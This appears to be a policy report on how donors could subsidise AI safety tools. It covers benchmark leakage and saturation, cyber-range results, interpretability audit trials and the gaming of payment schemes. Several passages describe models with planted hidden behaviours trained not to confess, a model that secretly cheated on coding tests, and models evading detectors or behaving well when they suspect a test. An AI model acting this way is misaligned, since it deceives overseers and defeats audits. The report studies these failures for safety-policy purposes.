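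Suppose α and β are both one half and a company doubles its computing for both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, its odds of avoiding disaster improve by 19 per cent. If θ is 1.5, they get 16 per cent worse, because the gain in performance makes the system harder to control and the extra safety work doesn't fully make up for it. Companies can also change how they split their computing, but in the simulations, cheaper computing for identical companies still raised safety if θ was below α/β and lowered it if θ was above.

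Governments already subsidise computing whether or not it is used for safety. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* explains that the US research tax credit covers some rented computing, and that Treasury rules limit which rentals count. OpenAI wants those rules relaxed. In the model, making computing cheaper in this way could raise or lower safety.

Subsidising only the most careful developer could backfire, because in the model a modest subsidy to one company can put pressure on its rivals to cut corners. Jensen and colleagues found that helping a company only somewhat more worried about safety than its competitor often made a disaster more likely. A very large subsidy to one company made disaster very unlikely, because the others could no longer compete and the winner could be careful without losing. That result assumes that companies care about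 performance only as a way to win. Such a large subsidy would also let donors choose who wins the race, which many people would find alarming in itself.

Nobody has measured θ for real AI systems well enough to tell which case applies. The three researchers also solved the model by computer at many chosen settings rather than proving the results, so they may have missed exceptions.

Their follow-up work is closer to a subsidy for safety tools. A summary, *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, compares three alternatives to subsidising computing in general:

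- a subsidy that companies can spend only on safety research
- a subsidy on all spending for companies whose plans an auditor certifies as safe enough
- a penalty for companies that fail the same audit

The safety-only subsidy, the certified subsidy and the penalty all promoted safety better than general computing subsidies. The certified subsidy and the penalty could do significantly better than the safety-only subsidy on both safety and cost. Under the certified subsidy, an auditor judges how safe a company will be after receiving the money, so a company can't qualify on its past record and then become careless.

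A payment for using a safety tool is a fairly narrow safety-only subsidy. It lowers the price of one kind of safety work, but the developer can still do less of another. Paying for a certified level of safety would prevent that, but current evaluations can't measure the level reliably, so for now donors may have to pay for the testing itself.

Rewards may also speed up AI development. Using an earlier model of a technology race, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) found in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* that rewarding companies that follow safety measures can make development both safe and faster in several scenarios. A government worried about foreign competition would welcome the extra speed, but a donor who wants more time to solve safety problems might not.

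Developers could pay for the subsidy. Tsoy suggests a regulator could finance part of a safety subsidy by raising taxes on the companies in the market. In the worked example, a $37 million fund would require about $1.54 million a year from each of the eight developers, a very small expense for the largest.

### Tax credits as refunds

In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation began pressing Republicans to include a tax credit for AI safety in that year's budget package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The group's memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, proposes a 25 per cent credit on spending in eight research areas, expiring after ten years. Developers would have to publish their findings and maintain a publicly available policy on managing risks.

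If purchases of outside tools counted as research spending, a 25 per cent credit would refund $0.51 million of the $2.04 million price in the worked example. In that example, nobody builds the test until the refund reaches about 75 per cent of the price. A 25 per cent credit might still be enough for tools that nearly pay for themselves, but it wouldn't be enough for a tool whose benefits go mostly to outsiders.

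The eight areas include data privacy and protection against hackers, which developers already pay for in their own interest. To avoid rewarding existing spending, the proposal requires a developer to spend more than it did the year before. But the group's worked example in Haykel, *AI Security Tax Incentives*, applies the 25 per cent to all $40 million of the developer's spending. A developer that had spent $39 million the year before would earn a $10 million credit by adding $1 million, while one that had spent $41 million would get nothing. A credit on the increase alone would be much better value for the taxpayer, because it would pay the first developer $250,000.

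Haykel also describes the $10 million as tax-free income for the developer. At the federal corporate rate of 21 per cent, that would save the developer only $2.1 million, or about 5 per cent of its spending. A true 25 per cent credit would take the full $10 million off its tax bill, a difference large enough to determine whether the policy has any effect.

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) suggests the nearest proposal to a payment on use, an "AI Safety Usage Credit" for customers of AI services that pass a safety certification. The credit could, for example, take 10 per cent off the price of each token (the small unit of text by which providers charge). It would reward customers for using a certified model, so toolmakers would benefit only indirectly, when model developers bought tests to help them pass.

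The credit could also be very expensive. If all of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 had qualified, the credit would have cost $1.7 billion for that quarter, which is more than the whole vaccine fund and enough for a toolmaker to build a great many tests. In its favour, the credit would also reach foreign developers who wanted American customers.

Arbel would give developers a separate credit for safety research, modelled on the one that has encouraged drug companies to work on rare diseases since 1983. A developer could, however, label ordinary work on capabilities as safety research. Arbel replies that developers already have every reason to spend on capabilities, so diverting a modest safety subsidy to that work would make no economic sense. But relabelling is easier than diverting the subsidy, because developers could collect the credit for capabilities work they were already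 doing.

In *Racing to Safety*, Arbel and the tax scholar Mirit Eyal-Cohen do plan for audits, and they would also take tax benefits back from developers that turn out to be unsafe. Narotzki, reviewing an earlier draft, notes that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge such claims and that widely accepted measures of AI safety don't exist yet.

Since 2018, Maryland has given small businesses a tax credit for half the cost of cybersecurity products and services from local companies, up to $50,000 per buyer. By June 2023, only 86 businesses had received it, fewer than 0.1 per cent of those eligible by size (Hill, MacDonagh and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation of the Credit for the Purchase of Cybersecurity Technology or Services*). The credits totalled $2.1 million, and almost half went to customers of a single seller, which advertised the scheme on its website.

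The evaluators thought the credit was likely to reward purchases that businesses would have made anyway, because it covers all of a buyer's spending instead of only the increase. They recommended that legislators consider ending it and trying grants or other options. They didn't measure how many purchases the credit caused.

One likely reason for the low take-up is that Maryland's credit is non-refundable, so a company that owes no tax gets nothing from it. This would matter for AI developers too, since some lose money. Haykel suggests letting those developers receive the credit as cash or sell it.

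A 2026 bill would have made Maryland's credit refundable and opened it to larger buyers. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) assumed that this would raise awards from just over $400,000 a year to the full $4 million available. The bill died in a House committee, according to LegiScan's *MD SB25* (2026), so that assumption was never tested.

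## Which safety tools wear out with use

The antibiotic schemes stopped paying by volume because each prescription shortens the drug's useful life. Most safety tools don't have this problem. A program that sorts a model's activity into features works as well on its thousandth run as on its first. But a secret test loses value once developers learn the questions, so a donor who pays for each run could help make it useless.

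Tests also lose value because AI models improve, so a test that was hard last year may be easy now even if its use was limited.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put both kinds of loss into one formula. It applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. The power of one question to tell the best models apart is

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

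Here θ is the question's difficulty and *c* is the ability of the best models. φ is highest when θ = *c*, because a question that all models pass or all fail can't distinguish between them. The last term, *z*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how familiar the question already is to developers or their models.

Suppose a new, unseen question has a power of 1. If leaks raise *z* to 0.5, its power halves. If models improve until φ falls to 0.2, the question loses four-fifths of its power even if nobody has seen it. Secrecy keeps *z* low but has no effect on *c*.

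### How test questions leak

A test leaks most simply when someone posts its questions online and a developer later collects the page as training data. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Developers can also wear out a test without training on its questions. If they repeatedly check which questions a model failed, adjust the model and retest it, they will gradually fit the model to the test, and its score will rise faster than its ability.

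Some safety tools wear out through good safety practice. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it checked that the model resists jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules) found in earlier testing. It also ran new rounds of attacks, since passing the old checks doesn't show that a model will resist new ones. Training a model against a detector can also make the detector less informative, because the model may learn to avoid detection without losing the bad behaviour.

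One well-documented leak affected SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from open-source projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) says the company used such tasks to help track the risk of models acting on their own. Eighteen months later, the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its ID.

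OpenAI didn't calculate how much this raised scores, but its figures give a rough idea. Its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. They make up 6.2 per cent of the benchmark, slightly more than the 6 percentage points by which the best score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. Memory may not explain all 31 solutions, but in one case the model's written reasoning referred to a setting that appeared in the software's release notes and not in the problem.

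Paying for each run would hardly have affected this leak, because the problems and their solutions were public before the benchmark existed, and developers commonly train on public code. Donors therefore can't measure wear by counting runs, since one careless upload could expose a test more than a thousand runs on an isolated computer would.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of leaks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on the public part of that benchmark rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The company then estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. A model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these had checks so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. Neither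 use nor time caused these faults, so they are one reason to validate a test before subsidising it.

### Tests that better models overtake

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges, The Last Ones. The range simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts but failed on a harder range, Cooling Tower. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

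AISI had already warned that ranges without defences would stop distinguishing between the best models, and it built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run, 23 in all. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

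The result doesn't show that a member of the public could use these models to hack a real company because, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, AISI had switched off the safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Zero Energy still has some value as a test, since OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Success or failure alone no longer separates the two models that succeeded, but they differed in speed, with median times of 15.4 and 42.6 hours.

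The models beat Zero Energy the first time AISI tested them on it, so overuse can't have worn it out. A payment scheme that discouraged use would not have made the range last longer.

Many other benchmarks no longer separate the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found 29 highly saturated, meaning that the top scores were too close together to tell the models apart reliably. They calculate a ratio, *R*, by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the uncertainty in that gap. The saturation index is exp(−*R*²), and they call 0.7 or above high. On a test of 400 questions, a best score of 90 per cent and a fifth-best of 85 per cent give an index of about 0.8, while a fifth-best of 70 per cent would lower it to 0.07.

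Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43 per cent were saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those more than five years old. The trend with age wasn't statistically significant, but the rate among the newer benchmarks is high enough to worry anyone planning to pay for a test over several years.

A test that the best models have beaten can still be useful for assessing weaker ones. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. British and American government institutes used it to assess the Chinese model Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). About two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on it. The benchmark can't measure further progress by the strongest models, but it could still show when a cheaper or openly available model becomes dangerous.

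### What a short life does to a long commitment

The pneumococcal vaccine contracts could run for ten years because the vaccines were still useful at the end. A test may not last as long as the contract that pays for it. The invented $20 million test from the previous section had a useful life of three years. If all its other figures stay the same, a shorter life changes the results as follows:

| Useful life | Break-even top-up per developer-year | Fund | Average net benefit |
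|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1.54 million | $37 million | $29.5 million |
| 2 years | $2.38 million | $38 million | $13 million |
| 18 months | $3.21 million | $38.5 million | $4.75 million |
| 1 year | $4.88 million | $39 million | −$3.5 million |
| 8 months | $7.38 million | $39.3 million | −$9 million |

The fund has to be about the same size however long a test lasts, because the toolmaker has the same development cost to recover. Donors get less protection for their money from a test that wears out sooner, and one that lasts less than about 15 months isn't worth building. For comparison, SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months.

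The toolmaker also takes a risk. Suppose it accepts a top-up of $1.54 million expecting three years of sales, but better models make the test useless after one year. It will have earned $13.3 million after upkeep, and will lose money even though the test worked. Donors could reduce this risk by paying more in the first year and less later.

The rules for which tools qualify can also go out of date. In April 2026, a promise to subsidise any range harder than The Last Ones would have looked demanding, but by December it could have obliged donors to pay for a range that the best models already beat every time. It would be safer to define difficulty relative to the best models available when the toolmaker delivers the test. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1 and 10 per cent on a new benchmark. It also reports a more extreme suggestion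 from Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that a model three times better would still score zero.

Such a test would stay useful for longer but couldn't yet distinguish between models, so developers might not pay to run it. A toolmaker paid per run could go bankrupt before the test became useful. A fixed fee, like the one the NHS pays for an antibiotic that few patients need yet, would keep the toolmaker in business.

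### Which payment suits which tool

Use-linked payments suit most analysis software, because running it doesn't make it less useful. One example is optstop, a free program from AISI that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are stable. One developer's use of it doesn't make it worse for others. Donors should still pay for each year a developer uses a tool, because paying per run would reward pointless repetition. An interpretability tool no longer fits this group if developers start training models against its results.

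Some tools become more valuable as more people use them. Suppose developers share reports of incidents in which their AI systems misbehaved, and each contributes five. Each member can read 15 reports from the others if there are four members, and 35 if there are eight. A developer that joins therefore helps the others, which is a good reason to subsidise joining. The subsidy should be largest at the start, when a new member gets few reports in return for its own, and could end once membership is worthwhile without it. Paying for every report would be riskier, since members could submit trivial ones. Shared testing computers are similar because more users can split the fixed costs, at least until the machines are full.

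For secret tests, a delinked payment is the better default. Building these tests costs far more than running them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy used $168 of computing, according to Constantin, while the range took five months to build. If building it had cost $1 million, the toolmaker would have had to charge about $43,000 for each of the 23 successful runs to recover that. A toolmaker paid per run would find it hard to turn away a developer that wanted ten more tries. With a fixed annual fee, the toolmaker could refuse without losing income.

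Computing costs should be separate from that fee. AISI has warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports. A toolmaker that had to pay for computing out of a fixed fee would save money by stopping each test early. Donors could instead reimburse computing costs up to an agreed limit.

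### Whether donors can still pay for a secret test by the run

A toolmaker can replace exposed questions with new ones, whereas a drug company can't undo resistance. The toolmaker could therefore charge enough for each run to replace the questions it exposes. If a run exposes 50 questions and each costs $2,000 to replace, a price of $100,000 would cover the replacements. Developers would then run the test only when the result was worth that much to them. A subsidy on every run would lower the price they pay and encourage them to use up questions faster. Donors could avoid most of this by subsidising only the first run on each new model, which gives the public the most information, and leaving developers to pay the full price for repeats.

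Fresh questions can sharply lower a model's test score. GPT-6 Astra's score on ExploitBench fell from 100 to 39.0 per cent when OpenAI rebuilt the test with software flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of that fall may have come from the new flaws being harder, not just unfamiliar to the model. The security training company Hack The Box already sells this kind of renewal in a cyber range with thousands of continuously updated targets, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Hack The Box launches AI cyber range & unveils red team certification* (2025).

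New software flaws turn up all the time, but scarce experts must write every question in a test of knowledge about nerve agents. Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of good questions rises ever faster as models improve. Their evidence comes from micro1, a company that hires professionals to train and test AI. Workers there earn more per hour than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This supports the claim that expertise is scarce, but it doesn't measure how quickly the cost of a test rises.

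Keeping benchmark questions secret costs less than replacing them, but evidence on how well it works is thin. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, and those could have become saturated because models improved, not because questions leaked. OpenAI recommends protecting questions with passwords and canary strings. Canary strings are marker texts that flag a document for exclusion from training data, so they work only if developers look for them and exclude the documents.

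A toolmaker can also run the test itself and give the developer only a score. This protects the questions, but the developer loses much of what it is paying for, because engineers need to see a failure to fix it. Esposito and Zhang suggest keeping the current questions secret while publishing who writes them, how the toolmaker checks for leaks and when it retires old ones. The toolmaker could also release retired questions so developers could learn about past failures without seeing the current test.

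Neither payment method ensures that the toolmaker replaces worn-out questions, and a toolmaker paid a fixed fee saves money by writing no new ones. The clause that requires it to update the test for new models should therefore also require it to replace questions that developers have already seen.

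## Deciding which tools qualify and proving they were used

Donors to the vaccine scheme could rely on regulators to judge whether a vaccine worked, by checking the results of trials that compared people who received it with people who didn't. The donors then only had to count doses. Donors to a scheme for safety tools would have to arrange the trials, find someone to act as the regulator and decide what to count.

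American states have begun to create something like a regulator for evaluators, but not for tools. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a California law of September 2026 that lets an organisation earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to hire a designated organisation. Kalkar and colleagues also want research bodies to validate the methods, much as drug companies must show that their laboratory tests suit their purpose, but the standards and institutions for this don't exist yet. Donors who wanted to start now would have to pay an independent panel to run the trials.

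### Can interpretability tools find a planted problem?

The closest equivalent to a vaccine trial is an experiment in which researchers train a model to misbehave in a specific way, then compare how often investigators find the fault with and without the tool.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and secret political loyalties, in copies of a Llama model. They combined two methods of planting each behaviour with two methods of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. An AI investigator ran 16 investigations of each model with each tool. In each investigation, it questioned the model and then made ten guesses at what the model was hiding.

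With ordinary chat, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the model. It uses a second AI system to write many fragments of raw text for the model to continue, and the continuations sometimes reveal the behaviour. Interpretability tools helped with the easiest group of models, averaging 46.9 per cent against 40.2 per cent for chat. On the models with the stronger training against confession, they did between 3 and 4 points worse than chat.

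Some of these failures came from the investigator. In a model that secretly cheated on coding tests, one tool picked up features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator saw these features but kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tool, so trial results would need updating as AI improves.

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, has done better on a single model. It consists of two AI systems, one trained to describe a model's internal activity in words and the other to reconstruct the activity from the description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a version of Claude with a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits. An investigator without access to the training data found the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the tool and less than 3 per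 cent of the time without it. Even with the tool, the investigator usually failed, and Anthropic both built the tool and ran the test.

The descriptions can also be wrong. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitoring model picked the true description over descriptions of other activity in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent description of the same activity with a few false claims, the model picked the true one only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

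Donors can't rely on the tool's own training score either. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that with longer training the reconstructions kept improving but the descriptions became less useful for some tasks, such as working out when a book was written.

### Do the results carry over to real problems?

How researchers plant a fault strongly affects whether a tool can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the tools' success still varied widely. The quirks were often hardest to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training, which is probably closer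 to how real faults arise. The type of fault also matters. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), three interpretability tools all helped an investigator find a planted racial bias, but one of them made a planted age bias harder to find.

Trials on faults that nobody planted have been more discouraging. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviour from ordinary use and looked for its causes by editing the prompt. One model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

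The researchers then showed other AI systems the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some of these systems could also use one of three interpretability tools, including a natural language autoencoder. None of the tools improved the predictions, whichever of the two models was studied and whichever of three model families the predictor came from. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk stands out because it has nothing to do with the conversation. The cause of a natural fault is already in the prompt, and the tools rarely show that it is the cause.

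This is strong evidence against paying for these tools on the basis of planted faults alone, but weaker evidence that they are useless. Anyone with access to the model can edit a prompt and see what happens, so nobody needs an interpretability tool for that. The tools are most needed for questions that no other method can answer, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Anthropic's tool found signs of such suspicion on 26 per cent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. No one knows the true figures, and a trial can only use questions with known answers, so it could not test the tools where they are most needed.

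### A draft specification for an interpretability tool

With those limits in mind, a donor's contract might say:

1. An AI investigator with the tool must identify the planted fault in at least 10 percentage points more runs than it does with the best method that doesn't read the model's internals, at the same cost.
2. The trial must cover at least 56 models and several ways of planting faults, including mixing them into the original training.
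3. Some models must have no planted fault, and the tool must not increase false alarms.
4. An independent panel must build the models and keep them secret from the toolmaker.
5. The tool must also improve predictions about natural faults, compared with reading the conversation alone.

The number of models matters because a tool can help a lot with one model and not at all with the next. Suppose its advantage varies between models with a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented figure). With 14 models, the standard error of the average advantage is 25/√14, or 6.7 points, so a 7-point gain could easily be luck. With 56 models, the standard error falls to 3.3 points, and a 10-point gain is unlikely to be luck.

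Existing methods can check all five conditions. The third is needed because every AuditBench model had a hidden behavior and the investigator was allowed ten guesses, but a developer can't delay a release over ten guesses.

No interpretability tool in AuditBench would have met the first condition, and none of the three that Karvonen and colleagues tested would have met the fifth. Donors would lose nothing by waiting for a tool that passed, but toolmakers may decide that they can't meet the conditions and not try.

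Donors could instead pay for any tool that finds hidden faults, just as the vaccine contracts specified the result and left the method to the company. The money might then go to tools that only prompt the model. Sheshadri and colleagues have already released tools of this kind, so subsidizing more of them would probably produce little that is new.

### A draft specification for a dangerous-capability evaluation

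For an evaluation, the panel has to find out whether a high score really means that a model is dangerous. A contract might require that:

1. the toolmaker states in advance which ability the test measures, what harm it could lead to and what score should prompt action
2. a model known to have the ability scores high and a model known to lack it scores low
3. giving the same answer every time, or refusing every question, doesn't earn a reassuring score
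4. a second team can reproduce the result from the written instructions
5. independent experts check a sample of the questions and answers for mistakes

The third condition may look too obvious to write down, but one published safety benchmark fails a version of it. R-Judge asks a model to label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated what a program would score if it always answered "unsafe". The benchmark's main measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, the program catches all of them and is right π of the time, so

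F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, which gives a score of 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe to some degree.

Reproducing a result depends on documentation, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, says developers often publish results from private tests with little detail. Even small omissions matter, because *EvalCards* (2025) points out that scores can change a lot with the wording of the prompt. The panel could read the full instructions in confidence, so the questions wouldn't have to be made public.

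The second condition is harder to meet for the worst dangers. Nobody should train a model to design nerve agents just to check that a test detects that ability, so the panel would have to use a difficult but harmless chemistry task and hope the result also holds for nerve agents.

The first condition includes a link between a score and actual harm, which scientists cannot yet establish. A vaccine trial counts people who fall ill, but a trial that counted attacks would be unethical. The best substitute is to give volunteers a safe laboratory task, let half of them use the model and compare the two groups. OpenAI's safety framework mentions laboratory studies as evidence the company may gather. These studies are slow and expensive, so donors would probably have to accept an evaluation that reliably measures an ability and let experts judge how large the danger is.

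### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A tool can pass a sound test and still not deserve a subsidy, if developers would have built or bought it anyway to improve their products. Ren, Basart and colleagues showed in *Safetywashing* (2024) how easily safety gets confused with general capability. They combined 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each of several dozen language models, then checked whether the more capable models also scored higher on safety. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean the two rankings were identical.

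For the chat models, the correlation was 82.2 per cent for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and 81.2 per cent for TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. Scores on two American college entrance tests in mathematics correlate about as strongly. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to. For a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), however, the correlation was −66.8 per cent, so more capable models tended to do worse.

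In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently. Scores on one social bias benchmark, which measures accuracy, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. It is often the only bias benchmark that developers report for new commercial models.

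The choice of measure also matters. Wang and colleagues found that one R-Judge measure had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge, while another, the share of harmless records that a model correctly passes, had a correlation of only 0.16. Small samples can mislead too. Scores on two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but 0.02 across 18 models.

A donor therefore shouldn't reject every tool whose scores rise with capability. A high correlation is a warning sign when a higher score is supposed to mean a safer model, but a test for dangerous chemistry knowledge should give higher scores to models that know more chemistry. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which can help with weapon design and so may count as less safe than the less capable GPT-2.

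For those tests, the panel could compare models of similar capability. Suppose each extra point of capability usually brings 0.8 points on a safety benchmark. If a developer uses a new tool and its next model gains 10 points of capability and 9 of safety, 8 of those 9 would probably have come anyway. The panel would need dozens of models to estimate that rate reliably.

Even then, the comparison wouldn't show what the developer would have bought without the subsidy. For example, a tool that cuts made-up answers could pass easily even though developers already want one.

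### What to count as one use

Once a tool qualifies, donors have to decide what they are paying for. There are at least four candidates.

| Unit | How to meter it | How to fake it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for one developer for one year | Contract and bank records | The toolmaker secretly returns the developer's payment | Whether anyone runs the tool |
| Run | Logs that the software produces | A script repeats the same run all night | Whether anyone reads the result |
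| Model tested | A dated report tied to one version of the model | The developer makes trivial changes and calls it a new model | How thorough the test was |
| Release decision informed | Minutes and a written response to the findings, dated before release | Staff add a reference to the findings after deciding | Whether the decision would have been the same anyway |

Licences are the easiest to check but give no protection against collusion. In the earlier worked example, a developer pays $0.5 million a year and donors add $1.54 million. If the toolmaker secretly returns the $0.5 million, the two companies can split the $1.54 million without anyone installing the software. Unless the developer bears the cost itself, its payment doesn't show that the tool is useful, so donors would need the right to inspect both companies' accounts.

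Runs are the easiest to fake. The test from the start of the report costs $100 a run, with donors paying $40. If the computing costs $5 a run, a toolmaker and a developer working together could make $35 from every pointless run, or $350,000 from ten thousand runs in one night.

The number of models tested is a better guide to safety because a developer releases only a limited number. Donors would have to define what counts as a new model, perhaps one that the developer releases to the public under a new name or after a major round of training. They would also have to specify the tests, because otherwise a ten-minute check would earn the same subsidy as a month's work.

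Informing a release decision comes closest to the benefit donors want. Anthropic announced that it had used natural language autoencoders in safety checks before releasing two models, but it didn't name a release that the tool delayed or changed. Donors shouldn't require a tool to delay or change a release, because a clean result can be just as informative and the requirement would give toolmakers a reason to raise false alarms. Paying whenever a developer documents that it considered the results would be too lax, since a manager can consider a report in five minutes. The United States faced a similar problem when it subsidized electronic health records, and it attached rules on "meaningful use" to the payments.

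### How a reward for open-source software drew spam

The tea protocol is an example of how badly an automatic count can go wrong. This blockchain-based system rewards open-source developers with digital tokens, using measures of how much other software relies on theirs. Developers of widely used free software often earn little from it, so the aim was much like that of a subsidy for safety tools.

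People responded by publishing huge numbers of useless packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. OSV's *Malicious code in tealoveness74 (npm)* (2025), the public record for one package, describes scripts that generate copies, give them random names and publish them to raise the author's reputation score. Many packages also listed one another as components, so each looked as if other software needed it.

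AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* reports that the company's researchers had found more than 150,000 such packages as of 12 November 2025. The security company Sonatype had reported 15,000 in April 2024, so the known total had grown tenfold in about 19 months. According to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign*, other reports had found roughly 80,000 packages from 18 accounts. AWS doesn't say how many tokens the spammers collected.

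Safety tools are unlikely to attract spam on this scale, because the contracts would be signed by a handful of known companies, whereas the tea protocol dealt with anonymous digital wallets. Known companies can also be fined. Suppose auditors would catch one sham licence in five. A company that cheats would keep $1.54 million each time it escaped detection, so the fine when it was caught would have to exceed $6.2 million, on top of repayment, for cheating to lose money on average. If donors paid per run and let software approve the claims, they would be much more vulnerable to spam, as the tea protocol was.

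### Evaluators who depend on the companies they test

Some of the worst distortions would happen without fraud. A developer usually chooses who evaluates its models and can choose someone else next time, so a strict evaluator may lose work to a lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Risky mortgage securities got top ratings, and investors who had trusted those ratings lost heavily when the housing market fell.

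Paying for use would make leniency more profitable for evaluators. Suppose three developers would hire a strict evaluator and six would hire a lenient one. At $0.5 million per contract, the lenient evaluator would earn $1.5 million a year more than the strict one. With a top-up of $1.54 million on each contract, it would earn $6.1 million more. Donors would pay about three-quarters of each fee, but developers would still decide who received it.

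A developer debugging its own model wants to find every fault, so a lenient tool is no use to it. The temptation to choose one is strongest when results are public or when a law requires them. Illinois will require large developers to have annual outside audits from 2028, so more companies will soon have a reason to want a lenient audit.

Concern for their reputation should encourage auditors to be rigorous when failures come to light quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that an auditor's reputation rests almost entirely on the quality and integrity of its work. But an evaluator that misses a rare danger may look competent for years, and the rating agencies failed to be rigorous even though they had reputations to protect.

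Developers also have power over evaluators who take no money, because they control access to their models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe a model risk losing access to it. A December 2025 review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gave OpenAI's framework 25 per cent for replication by outsiders, because the company promised outside tests only when it thought them necessary.

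Donors could make some rules a condition of the subsidy. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a public register of financial ties, limits on selling other services to the same client and a waiting period before staff move between auditor and developer. Kalkar and colleagues also propose slipping secret practice cases into evaluators' normal work. A donor could do this by sending an evaluator models with known faults and suspending the subsidy if it missed too many. Under all these rules, the developer could still choose its evaluator. Preventing that would take something like a pooled fund that assigns the work.

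### What an outside payer can verify

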